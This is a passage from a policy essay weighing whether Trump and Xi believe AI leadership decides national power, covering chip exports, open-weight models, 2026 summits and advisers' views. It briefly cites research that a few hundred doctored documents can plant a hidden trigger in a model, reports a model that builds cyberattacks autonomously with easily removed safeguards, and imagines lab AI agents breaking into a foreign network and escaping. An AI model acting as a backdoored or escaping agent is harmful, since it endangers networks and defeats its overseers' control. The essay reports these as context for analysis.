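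The refusal may also have hurt China less than the chips piled up in Hong Kong suggest. Chinese companies can still use chips barred from the mainland in data centres abroad, so Chinese developers get compute while companies at home still have to buy from Huawei. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access makes renting abroad much harder. If Beijing continues to block the H200s after its companies lose that option, the refusal will be a clearer sign that its leaders don't think the next two or three years are decisive. If it lets them all in, it will look more like Beijing refused them earlier because it was confident that rented chips would be enough.

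Fear of sabotage is another possible motive for restricting chip purchases. In testimony to the USCC, Lohn (2026) cited American research showing that 250 doctored documents are enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and said Chinese officials had probably read it. He called China's incentives "mixed", because Beijing bans American models and restricts chip purchases while trying to acquire American expertise, hardware and models. An official who thinks any American product may be sabotaged will be wary of the H200 regardless of his views on AGI.

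Refusing the chips also prevents Trump from presenting the sales as a favour that China must return. On 23 November a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether Beijing was in talks to buy less advanced American chips. Guo replied only that China had made its position on export controls clear. A week earlier he had called the controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Beijing therefore complains that Washington withholds chips, while itself refusing many of the chips on offer. Chinese officials may want the newer chips and chipmaking tools that remain off limits, or they may object mainly to a foreign government deciding what China can buy.

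### Whether Beijing runs a central AGI project

Public evidence suggests that China has many separate efforts rather than a single national programme to build AGI. Chan doubts that policymakers aim for AGI, though he acknowledges that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving it. The national programmes he describes are meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government. Cities and provinces have backed AGI research, but Jamestown's examples from Beijing and Anhui, a city institute and a prize competition, are much smaller than a Manhattan Project.

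The Chinese government supports its frontier AI companies. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China concluded that leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. This support is spread over several competing companies. When officials rationed H200s in July, they offered them to several firms instead of giving them all to whichever laboratory was closest to AGI. An order for Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek to pool their researchers and chips would be one sign that the government was treating AI as a national emergency.

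A secret project could escape public notice, and both the USCC and the House committees put some material in classified annexes. But a project that aimed to overtake the Americans with the largest models would need hundreds of thousands of good chips, and it would be odd for its managers to leave so many in a Hong Kong warehouse. Such a project could be using smuggled chips or a method that needs much less compute, but there is no public evidence of one that does either.

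### What AI+ has produced

If Chinese leaders care most about diffusion, the results of AI+ should matter more to them than a model's rank on a leaderboard. The State Council wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027, but so far the available figures mostly measure activity rather than use. The internet regulator had recorded 1,177 registrations of generative AI services by early 2026, almost a quarter of them from organisations linked to the state, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. These registrations don't show whether factories or clinics use the services. Chen and Rithmire also found that deployment was still concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai.

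Chen and Rithmire's main case study, the Shenzhen robot maker UBTECH, shows how money moves under the programme. The city government of Liuzhou, a car-making centre in southern China, invested 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in the company so that its robots would enter the local supply chain. UBTECH's plant there reportedly made its first Walker S2 humanoid robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. This is fast, but public money can raise output whether or not the robots are useful. Chen and Rithmire warn that the same kind of industrial policy has already left China with too much factory capacity, weak demand at home and pressure to export the surplus. They add that automation may worsen youth unemployment.

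Paul Triolo thinks that AI may be spreading faster through Chinese companies than American ones, and that Chinese consumers fear it less. He told Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, that China's best open-weight models can handle most tasks and are cheaper to run. But Zheng also describes industrial applications as only "slowly maturing" and reports that Chinese companies lack the advanced hardware to expand inference fast enough to meet demand.

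These results are weak evidence of how strongly Xi believes in the programme, because campaigns like this are normal in China. Beijing announces a target, provinces and cities turn it into local targets, and officials find projects to count towards them. Beijing promoted solar panels and electric cars the same way. Using this system for AI suggests that leaders see AI as a new industrial technology of a kind they already know how to promote.

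### Nvidia chips for the army

China's military has been more willing to use American hardware than the rest of the government. On 18 November 2026 the USCC reported that the military was seeking Nvidia's best chips for "intelligentised warfare", its term for building AI into weapons, command systems, logistics and the steps from finding a target to striking it. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trail those of Nvidia and AMD. Stan quotes the commission's judgment that the gap in compute is "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls".

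*算力缺口「相當大」！* (2026) ("A 'substantial' compute gap!"), from the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, describes procurement records in the commission's evidence. They show that units linked to the army repeatedly tried to buy Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. More recently, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under American sanctions, bought H200s and rented computing power. A separate Reuters review found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects that use restricted Nvidia chips.

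The procurement records barely change the estimate of what Xi thinks about AI and national power, because he would want the army to have good chips whether or not he believed AI leadership was decisive. Generals ask for better engines and radars too, and physicists were simulating nuclear explosions on supercomputers long before ChatGPT. The records do suggest how much his government fears hidden flaws in American chips. That fear should be greatest in the armed forces, which Xi commands as chairman of the party's Central Military Commission, yet the buyers in these records sought Nvidia chips. Protecting Huawei's market therefore seems at least as important a reason for restricting the H200 as fear of sabotage.

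### Open-weight models as evidence

Chinese companies publish most of their best models, which seems hard to reconcile with a belief that AI decides national power, because anyone can use a published model, including the American army. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Beijing company, could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House committees cite this finding and add that anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Beijing let Zhipu publish the model. If Chinese leaders expected models like this one to produce the decisive weapon, they would surely have wanted to keep it private.

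Alternatively, China may publish its models because it is behind. When the United States already has better models, China loses little by releasing its own, and it gains users. In August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Companies that rent access to American models can pay up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told Zheng that China hopes to create overseas markets for its technology and to secure a place in the next wave of development. Leaders who strongly believed that AI leadership decides national power might also release models, to earn money and to weaken American companies until China could overtake them.

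The chip shortage is a third possible explanation. A company that sells access to a closed model needs a great many inference chips to run it for every customer, whereas customers can run a published model on their own chips. Releasing open weights may therefore be the only way for firms short of hardware to win many users abroad, regardless of what Beijing thinks about the balance of power.

Wide use may bring advantages that a lead in capability does not. Luong argues that cheap open models let Chinese factories, warehouses and robots produce real-world data, which may compound into strengths that closed American models cannot easily match, even if they stay ahead on tests. A Chinese leader who accepted this argument would have a reason to care more about users than about AGI. But the argument is strongest inside China, because when Airbnb or a bank in Jakarta runs a Chinese model on its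 own machines, the developer learns little from that use.

China's publication of its AI models will be better evidence of what its leaders believe when the country has more to lose by it. Chan put Chinese models several months or more behind American ones in April 2026, but Zheng reported that several experts saw the gap narrowing or closed on some tests by July, and the House committees think Chinese models have already caught up in some parts of cybersecurity. If Beijing continues to let companies publish models that match or beat the best American ones, it probably doesn't think that models decide national power. Zheng described leading Chinese models as free to modify and sell under the MIT licence, but the House committees found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas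 access to its most advanced models. A ban on publishing those models would look a lot like the secrecy we should expect from leaders who strongly believe that AI decides national power, though a government might also impose one simply to charge more or to keep hacking tools away from criminals.

### What Congress claimed in November 2026

The House committees' joint report, published on 20 November after a seven-month investigation, calls the release of open-weight models "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". As evidence, it cites a State Council instruction to officials to build up open-source AI in China until it has "international influence", and writing by researchers at a state academy about combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". It also cites state funding that lets developers charge low prices that American rivals struggle to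 match.

The State Council's order is the best of this evidence because it comes from the government and states an aim. But that aim is influence, which is vaguer than dependence, and the phrase about binding customers comes from researchers who may have been proposing a policy rather than describing one. State support for loss-making companies is common in China and fits many goals. The plan the committees describe is commercially similar to Trump's AI Action Plan. The committees have shown that Beijing likes the influence that free models bring. They have less evidence that leaders chose open weights to trap customers, since companies short of chips had their own reasons to publish their models.

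The committees' account of Beijing also fits the weak sense better than the strong one. They compare Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment and DJI drones, cheap products that spread through American networks before Washington noticed and cost billions of dollars to replace. They say the stakes are higher this time. Yet they describe the United States as "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" and China as copying American models to close the gap. The copying method, distillation, trains a weaker model on answers collected in bulk from a better one. Chan thinks it can improve a model only to a limited extent. Still, a government that has watched its companies stay close behind in this way has some reason to think that a lead in AI does not last.

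Dependence on Chinese models is also easier to escape than the comparison with Huawei suggests. The American coding company Cursor built its own model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Its new owner, SpaceX, has its own reason to switch because it makes a rival model. The committees estimate that replacing a model can take months. That is a nuisance for a company, but China would not have lasting dominance if it could lose its customers that quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees' chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure. Uren, who found the account of security risks "a bit handwavy", thinks the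 bigger danger is that cheap Chinese models will win the market.

The House Select Committee on China made a stronger claim in its investigation *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. It found that "both governments treat leadership in AI as a national security priority" and that "Beijing wants control of the full AI stack", meaning everything from chipmaking machines to finished applications. The committee published the investigation on 16 April (*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026), but the Indian news agency ANI presented it as new on 17 November in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). A chapter of the USCC's November report, "Silicon to Sovereignty", has a similar theme.

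The House investigators documented how China acquires AI technology. It is the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment, buys large numbers of chips legally, smuggles others and copies American models through fraudulent accounts. This shows that Chinese buyers badly want the technology, and it supports the claim about controlling every layer. But the first half of the investigation's title soon fit less well. Three months after the investigation appeared, officials in Beijing were deciding how tightly to limit their companies' purchases of H200s. They were still eager to buy chipmaking machines, which would help China do without imported chips.

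## How the two leaders answered calls to slow down and to cooperate in 2026

Each government can change its chip rules or its budget alone, but slowing down is harder because a leader has to trust that the rival will slow down too. In 2026 people in the AI industry asked for a slower pace, and Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, with AI on the agenda each time. A leader who holds the strong belief should refuse any limit without strict inspections if ahead, and should press for a binding halt or speed up if behind.

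### What the laboratories asked for

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

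The calls continued after the Washington summit. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in an essay that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

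Amodei and Wang had both helped spread the strong claim about AI. Amodei had hoped that democracies might win an "eternal 1991", and Wang had co-written the comparison of a country with superintelligence to the conquistadors. If Trump had got the strong belief from people like them, he would probably also have heard that they now doubted anyone could control the result. He could discount their advice, since a shared pace would suit companies already in front. But he would have to explain why he trusted their forecasts about AI but dismissed their warnings.

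### Trump's refusal to brake

On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared the warnings to things he calls hoaxes, including climate change and the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. He said people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

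Trump also rejected joint work with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. Separately, at the launch of a government website, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American AI companies, as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports.

A president with the strong belief would make Trump's remark about leading, but so would a carmaker with a better engine. His worry about American companies doesn't depend on any view of the balance of power. His refusal to slow down is also weak evidence of the strong belief, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a president with that belief would refuse with probability 0.95, and one who cares mainly about investment and growth would refuse with probability 0.8. The refusal then multiplies the odds that Trump holds the strong belief by 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about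 1.2, which raises an estimate of 50% to 54%.

Trump's comparison of the warnings with hoaxes, however, suggests that he may doubt AI will bring lasting dominance. That hope and the fear that AI could kill everyone both assume that superintelligence will be enormously powerful. Someone could accept this assumption but reject the fear because he thinks the builders will stay in control. Trump did not make that argument. He compared the warnings to those about global warming, a danger he thinks people have invented. If he doubts that AI will be so powerful, he has little reason to expect it to end the rivalry with China. But this is weak evidence, since Trump calls many arguments he dislikes hoaxes.

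A leader who is ahead can also use negotiations to stay ahead, by asking the other side to accept limits. Trump did this with nuclear weapons. During Xi's visit, Trump urged arms control talks between the United States, Russia and China, according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026). But he wanted no joint governance of AI. His officials doubted that anyone could verify an AI agreement, which would explain the difference even if he thought AI was as important as nuclear weapons. But a leader who strongly believed that AI decides national power would have had good reason to work on verification, and Trump showed no interest in it.

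### A voluntary accord

Three days after he ruled out slowing AI development, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The Associated Press described this as the companies policing themselves. The accord has no legal force, but Trump called it "morally binding".

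The outside auditors resemble Amodei's first step, but the accord has no counterpart to his second, a coordinated pace, and none of the companies' promises limits how fast they can go. Trump also did not use the occasion to gain a say in who may use the most capable systems. A president who expected one of these companies to build the decisive weapon would surely want that say. The accord is consistent with Trump thinking that AI is useful and somewhat risky. It is equally consistent with him wanting to look responsible, in a month when many executives were warning about AI, without burdening companies he favours.

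His tone had softened a little by November. He told the APEC leaders' summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would "stifle" superintelligence. He also said the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that "we have to be careful", VOA reports. He no longer called the warnings a hoax, at least in front of that audience, but his policy on speed had not changed.

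### What Xi asked for

Xi asked for human control of AI but did not offer to develop it more slowly. In his July speech in Shanghai he insisted that AI stay in human hands. In September he said that the United States and China must jointly steer AI for good and keep it "always under human control", according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. That month a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering". Even when the party journal warned of an "intelligence explosion" in November, it did not call for a slowdown.

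China can keep people in charge of AI and still build it as fast as possible, so the principle does not slow it down. If Xi thought an American lead would soon become permanent, he should have wanted much more. He might have asked for a verifiable halt, or used China's hold on rare earths to demand the newest chips. There is no public sign that he asked for a halt, and his government was then keeping out most of the H200 chips on offer.

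Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who sits on the Politburo, came closer to expressing that fear. Briefing reporters after the Washington summit, he said that the two countries should draw on their respective strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other". He also said that Beijing understood fairness, one of three principles the presidents had adopted for the relationship, to include "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

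A trailing country that believed the dominance doctrine would want this promise from its rival. But Wang was describing the whole relationship, in a passage about zero-sum competition, and turned to AI only later. China also has a simpler use for the phrase, as an argument against export controls and tariffs. The White House listed the same three principles, respect, fairness and reciprocity, but Wang's explanation of them was his own.

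### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May produced new channels for consultation, including one on trade that became the Board of Trade. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project were uncertain how promising these channels were. Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries.

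According to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, Xi wanted to extend the trade-war truce, gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. A leader who strongly believed that AI leadership decides national power, but expected the decisive moment to come late, would want time because China could use it to build its own chips. A leader with a weak economy and no particular view of AI would also want time.

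Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an official dialogue on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. Trump meanwhile told Americans that the United States was far ahead. The public in each country could therefore believe that the other country needed the talks more.

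The first US-China dialogue on AI took place shortly before Xi reached Washington, as part of the regular trade negotiations. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry mentioned it after tariff cuts and the trade truce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and focused on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The setting suggests that both governments could treat AI as one more item of business. It is weaker evidence about Washington than it seems, because Bessent was handling much of Trump's China policy, including the tougher limits on renting chips abroad.

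*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Foreign Ministry, lists AI seventh among the summit's eight outcomes. The ministry added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Before the visit, Asia Times had expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the AI agenda, but it is absent from the ministry's list. If the American president thought a lead of a few months would settle the contest, he should have cared most about this subject, because American officials accuse Chinese companies of shortening the lead by copying American models. He may have raised it in private, but Beijing published no agreement on it.

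### One dialogue with two names

The White House announced that the two countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. It said both sides had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but only for "applicable technologies". Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name.

Beijing announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". When reporters asked about the difference in terms, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the American choice of term, and suggested that the two sides seek consensus as the technology develops, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The suggestion implies that they had not yet agreed on a term. Mint reported that China neither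 confirmed nor denied Trump's account of Xi's reaction.

Researchers use the new name for machines that can outthink everyone, but Trump uses it for AI in general, because he finds "artificial" inaccurate and the new name more "important". His use of it therefore doesn't show whether he expects such machines or just wants a grander name for the AI he has.

The episode is more useful as a warning about summit announcements, because the two governments' accounts differ on other points and even on a name.

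| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China respects the American choice of term |
| Talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue, next exchange by November 2026 | AI Dialogue, next exchange in November 2026 |
| Emergencies | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Relationship as a whole | Respect, fairness and reciprocity | The same, which for Wang Yi rules out seeking "unilateral absolute advantage" |
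| Human control, Shenzhen | People take part in any military decision, and AI may not carry out major military actions by itself | The two countries should keep AI under human control |

### An alarm line without a definition

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two presidents agreed on. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House did not define an incident when it announced the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other, and that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

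The channel is consistent with every reading of the leaders' rhetoric. Washington and Moscow set up their direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and both kept building nuclear weapons. They thought those weapons could decide everything, so they wanted to avoid a war by mistake. Governments also keep emergency lines for ordinary matters such as fishing disputes. A leader who uses talk of a race to help companies could agree to a channel without giving anything up.

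If the two governments used the channel honestly, they could give away valuable information about their AI. Suppose that an American laboratory's AI agents broke into a Chinese network. A useful warning would identify the model and explain how it got out and what it can do, and Beijing would learn something about American capabilities that it could not easily find out otherwise. A government that thought its lead was decisive would be tempted to say as little as possible. If either government ever sends such a warning, its contents will be much better evidence of what its leaders believe about AI than the agreement to have a channel.

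Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who had co-signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan, was already setting limits on international dialogue that weekend. He wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts saw no major breakthrough in the summit but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

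### People in military decisions

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on renting advanced chips abroad. They held hands in public that day and praised each other in their opening remarks. Trump said as long as the two of them were in charge "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

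The next day Bessent told CNBC what Trump and Xi had agreed on AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. He said that people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

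These are different promises. The first would require a person to take part every time an AI system chose a target. The last would allow a swarm of drones to pick its own targets for a week after a general ordered an attack. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved" either.

China's account was vaguer than Bessent's. Xinhua reported that Xi had asked Trump for joint work on AI's security risks and on keeping the technology "under human control". Xinhua's account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints beside Bessent's, contains nothing about military decisions. Perhaps the presidents discussed weapons and Xinhua left that out. Or Xi may have repeated his usual line about human control, and Bessent made it more specific. Given the episode with the name, the second possibility deserves to be taken seriously. VOA reports that no written statement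 from the talks included the understanding, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the affirmation. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more, by Bessent's account, but nobody has put it in writing.

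A promise like this could be a sacrifice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its enemies. If AI wins wars through speed, a commander who waits for a person's approval gives up part of the advantage, and a leader who strongly believes in AI's importance should hate to do that. But an outsider who watches a missile land can't tell whether a person or a program approved it. Neither side could catch the other breaking the promise, so neither gave anything up by making it.

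Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. This is a modest reason for wanting to be ahead, because it concerns protection from a particular threat and would hold even if no country could turn its lead into lasting dominance.

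### Whether either leader gave anything up

Xi made no identifiable concession on AI. He promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years, and invited 100,000 young Americans to visit China over five years. He did not promise to slow China's AI laboratories, stop them copying American models or let in inspectors. A leader who strongly believed that AI leadership decides national power might have behaved the same way in public while secretly speeding up AI development, but China's budgets and idle H200 chips make a secret effort hard to believe.

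Trump's concessions were about chips. He had already allowed sales of the H200, and on the Shenzhen trip he said that China might have Blackwells in two or three years. Someone who strongly believed that AI leadership decides national power would have kept both from China, and Trump got no limits on Chinese AI in return. He did hold back the newest chips, which Bessent described as a "very firm line", and he refused to share the technology. Those refusals are consistent with the strong belief, but the sales are stronger evidence against it than any agreement with Xi, because they gave China something it could use.

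Both governments have also put more work into trade than into AI. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither Reuters' account of his interview afterwards nor VOA's report on the meeting mentions such an exchange. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its agriculture working group was due to meet soon afterwards. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to begin with something easy.

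The two presidents expect to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit of large economies, on 14 and 15 December 2026, at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Gândul's *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami* (2026) ("Trump confirms Russia's participation in the G20 summit in Miami") gives the dates. The main business left over from Shenzhen is the tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so the summit is very unlikely to produce a joint slowdown. A smaller step, such as a written list of the military decisions that people must make, or a definition of the incidents each side must report, would at least make the promises of September and November specific enough to show whether either side had broken them.

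## Who shapes the leaders' views, and what is known of their private beliefs

Trump and Xi revealed little about their views at their summits, but the people around them talk more freely. Advisers disagree in public, former officials write essays, and the scientists and executives who brief leaders publish much the same arguments they make in briefings. These sources help show which ideas have reached a leader, but they are weaker evidence of which ones he accepted.

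In the May 2025 interview in which he worried about Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues. *AI 2027* describes an American company that hands its research over to AI, with a Chinese rival only months behind. In one of its two endings, people lose control of the systems and die, and in the other, a small group of Americans ends up with enormous power. So at least one American leader has read a detailed version of the strong belief that AI leadership decides national power, though he told his interviewer he was unsure what to do about it.

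### What Biden's officials have said since

In his last days as Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan told reporters that the next few years would settle whether AI ended in catastrophe and whether China or the United States came out ahead. He sounded less certain about a year later in a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Tal Feldman, which asked whether AI will go on to superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. They combined the possible answers into eight worlds without betting on any of them. The strong belief that AI leadership decides national power requires firm answers to the first two questions, which Sullivan still treated as open after four years of access to American intelligence on the subject.

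Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, was more definite about timing. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein in 2025 that the administration had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office, and that the next team would have to deal with it. Klein complained that people say perhaps the most transformative technology in history is two or three years away, but have little definite to say about what to do. Buchanan's account supports Transformer's report that some of Biden's officials expected AGI soon.

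Buchanan was less confident about the value of a lead. In a conversation late that year, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he argued that leading in compute gives the United States time but not safety, and that the advantage will disappear unless the government also builds power supplies, enforces its rules and uses AI in its own agencies. A lead that can disappear this way is not lasting dominance, although someone might think it would last once AI improves itself. Buchanan was defending policies he helped to write, so he had some reason to stress that his successors must finish the work.

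On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Colin Kahl, who ran policy at Biden's Pentagon, discussed what beating China would mean and named Chinese dominance of the global AI stack as a major concern. Trump's officials have a similar worry.

### Advisers who count customers

David Sacks was the official most responsible for Trump's AI policy until May 2026. In July 2025 he told an audience in Pittsburgh that if American companies had, say, 80% of the world market in five years, "it means we won", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. He said that if Huawei had 80%, the United States would have done something very wrong. MeriTalk reported that he also defended the spread of American chips abroad at the event, saying that diffusion "is how technology companies win".

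His deputy Sriram Krishnan was just as blunt two months later, saying "The metric is market share" in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested counting the tokens, or pieces of text, that each country's systems process. The article points out that the White House did not follow this logic consistently, since it was taking a cut of chipmakers' sales to China, money that American companies could have used to build faster.

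In an August 2025 post, reprinted in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks had also explained why he doubted the strong belief. He argued that if AI could rapidly improve itself, the leading model would pull away from the others. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar scores and companies kept leapfrogging one another, "which shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". The models were also becoming specialised, some better at coding and others at mathematics. He concluded that "Oppenheimer has left the building", but added that the race was dynamic and the situation could change.

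Sacks's post is the clearest rejection of the dominance doctrine by anyone close to Trump. It is a good argument about 2025, but not evidence of what will happen once AI does most of the research. The post was public and suited his preference for little regulation, but keeping a frightening claim about China would have served that preference at least as well.

A year later, Sacks was warning that the United States could lose the AI race to China, and he estimated that its lead was only six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat American systems on several tests and ranked first in coding ability. Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and proposals for officials to approve models before release, and added, "This is how you lose the AI race" (Axios, *Kimi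 K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

The two positions are compatible, because someone who counts customers should worry when a rival's product becomes better. But Sacks thought the companies should keep building both when American models were ahead and closely matched with one another and when a Chinese model caught up. By September, as co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, he was calling fears about AI "a panic" and saying that the Chinese would race ahead if Americans paused, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His dislike of regulation explains more of this record than any view of how much a lead is worth.

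### The quarrel over Megaspeed

Leaks show roughly what members of Trump's cabinet said to each other when they argued over China in November 2026. They disagreed about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Several departments wanted it on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods.

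Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that two days after the midterm elections, in the White House Situation Room, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the list. Lutnick said he would look into it. Their sources said Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts to act because he feared escalating the trade war. His department had not added any company to the list in more than a year. A department spokesperson said the conversation never happened.

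Bessent then took the argument to television, saying that Treasury, State, Defense and the trade representative had all wanted to list Megaspeed for months but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). He said he was frustrated because Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s". But Trump had approved the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100, so Bessent may have been speaking loosely about the generation to which both chips belong.

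Trump largely confirmed Lutnick's motive. In Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*, he says that Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing because otherwise "you could have a blow-up with China". He also ruled out firing Lutnick. Trump defended the delay even though the company was suspected of supplying China with the chips that the controls are meant to keep from it. The delay would have angered a president who strongly believed that AI leadership decides national power.

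Bessent and Rubio seem the cabinet members most likely to believe strongly that AI leadership decides national power. Rubio oversaw an intelligence memo on Megaspeed that Lutnick received in May, and Bessent got the rule on remote access that his department and the National Security Council had written. The rule's text mentions their role, which is unusual, and Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, said this suggested that others had pushed a reluctant Commerce Department to finish it, according to Prensa Libre's *La crisis de Nvidia pone al descubierto la creciente división* ("The Nvidia crisis exposes the growing split"). But within a week of the rule's publication, while H200 sales were still legal, Bessent said, "The proper chip restrictions are in place," according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He probably would have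 sought further restrictions if he believed that a lead of a few months in AI would decide national power for the century.

The leaks have their own bias. Bessent and Lutnick both wanted to be treasury secretary and had clashed over trade since Trump chose Bessent, so each man's friends had reasons to leak. But the reported arguments are about smuggling, enforcement and the risk of annoying Beijing. Nobody is reported to have argued about AGI or what China could do with a lead.

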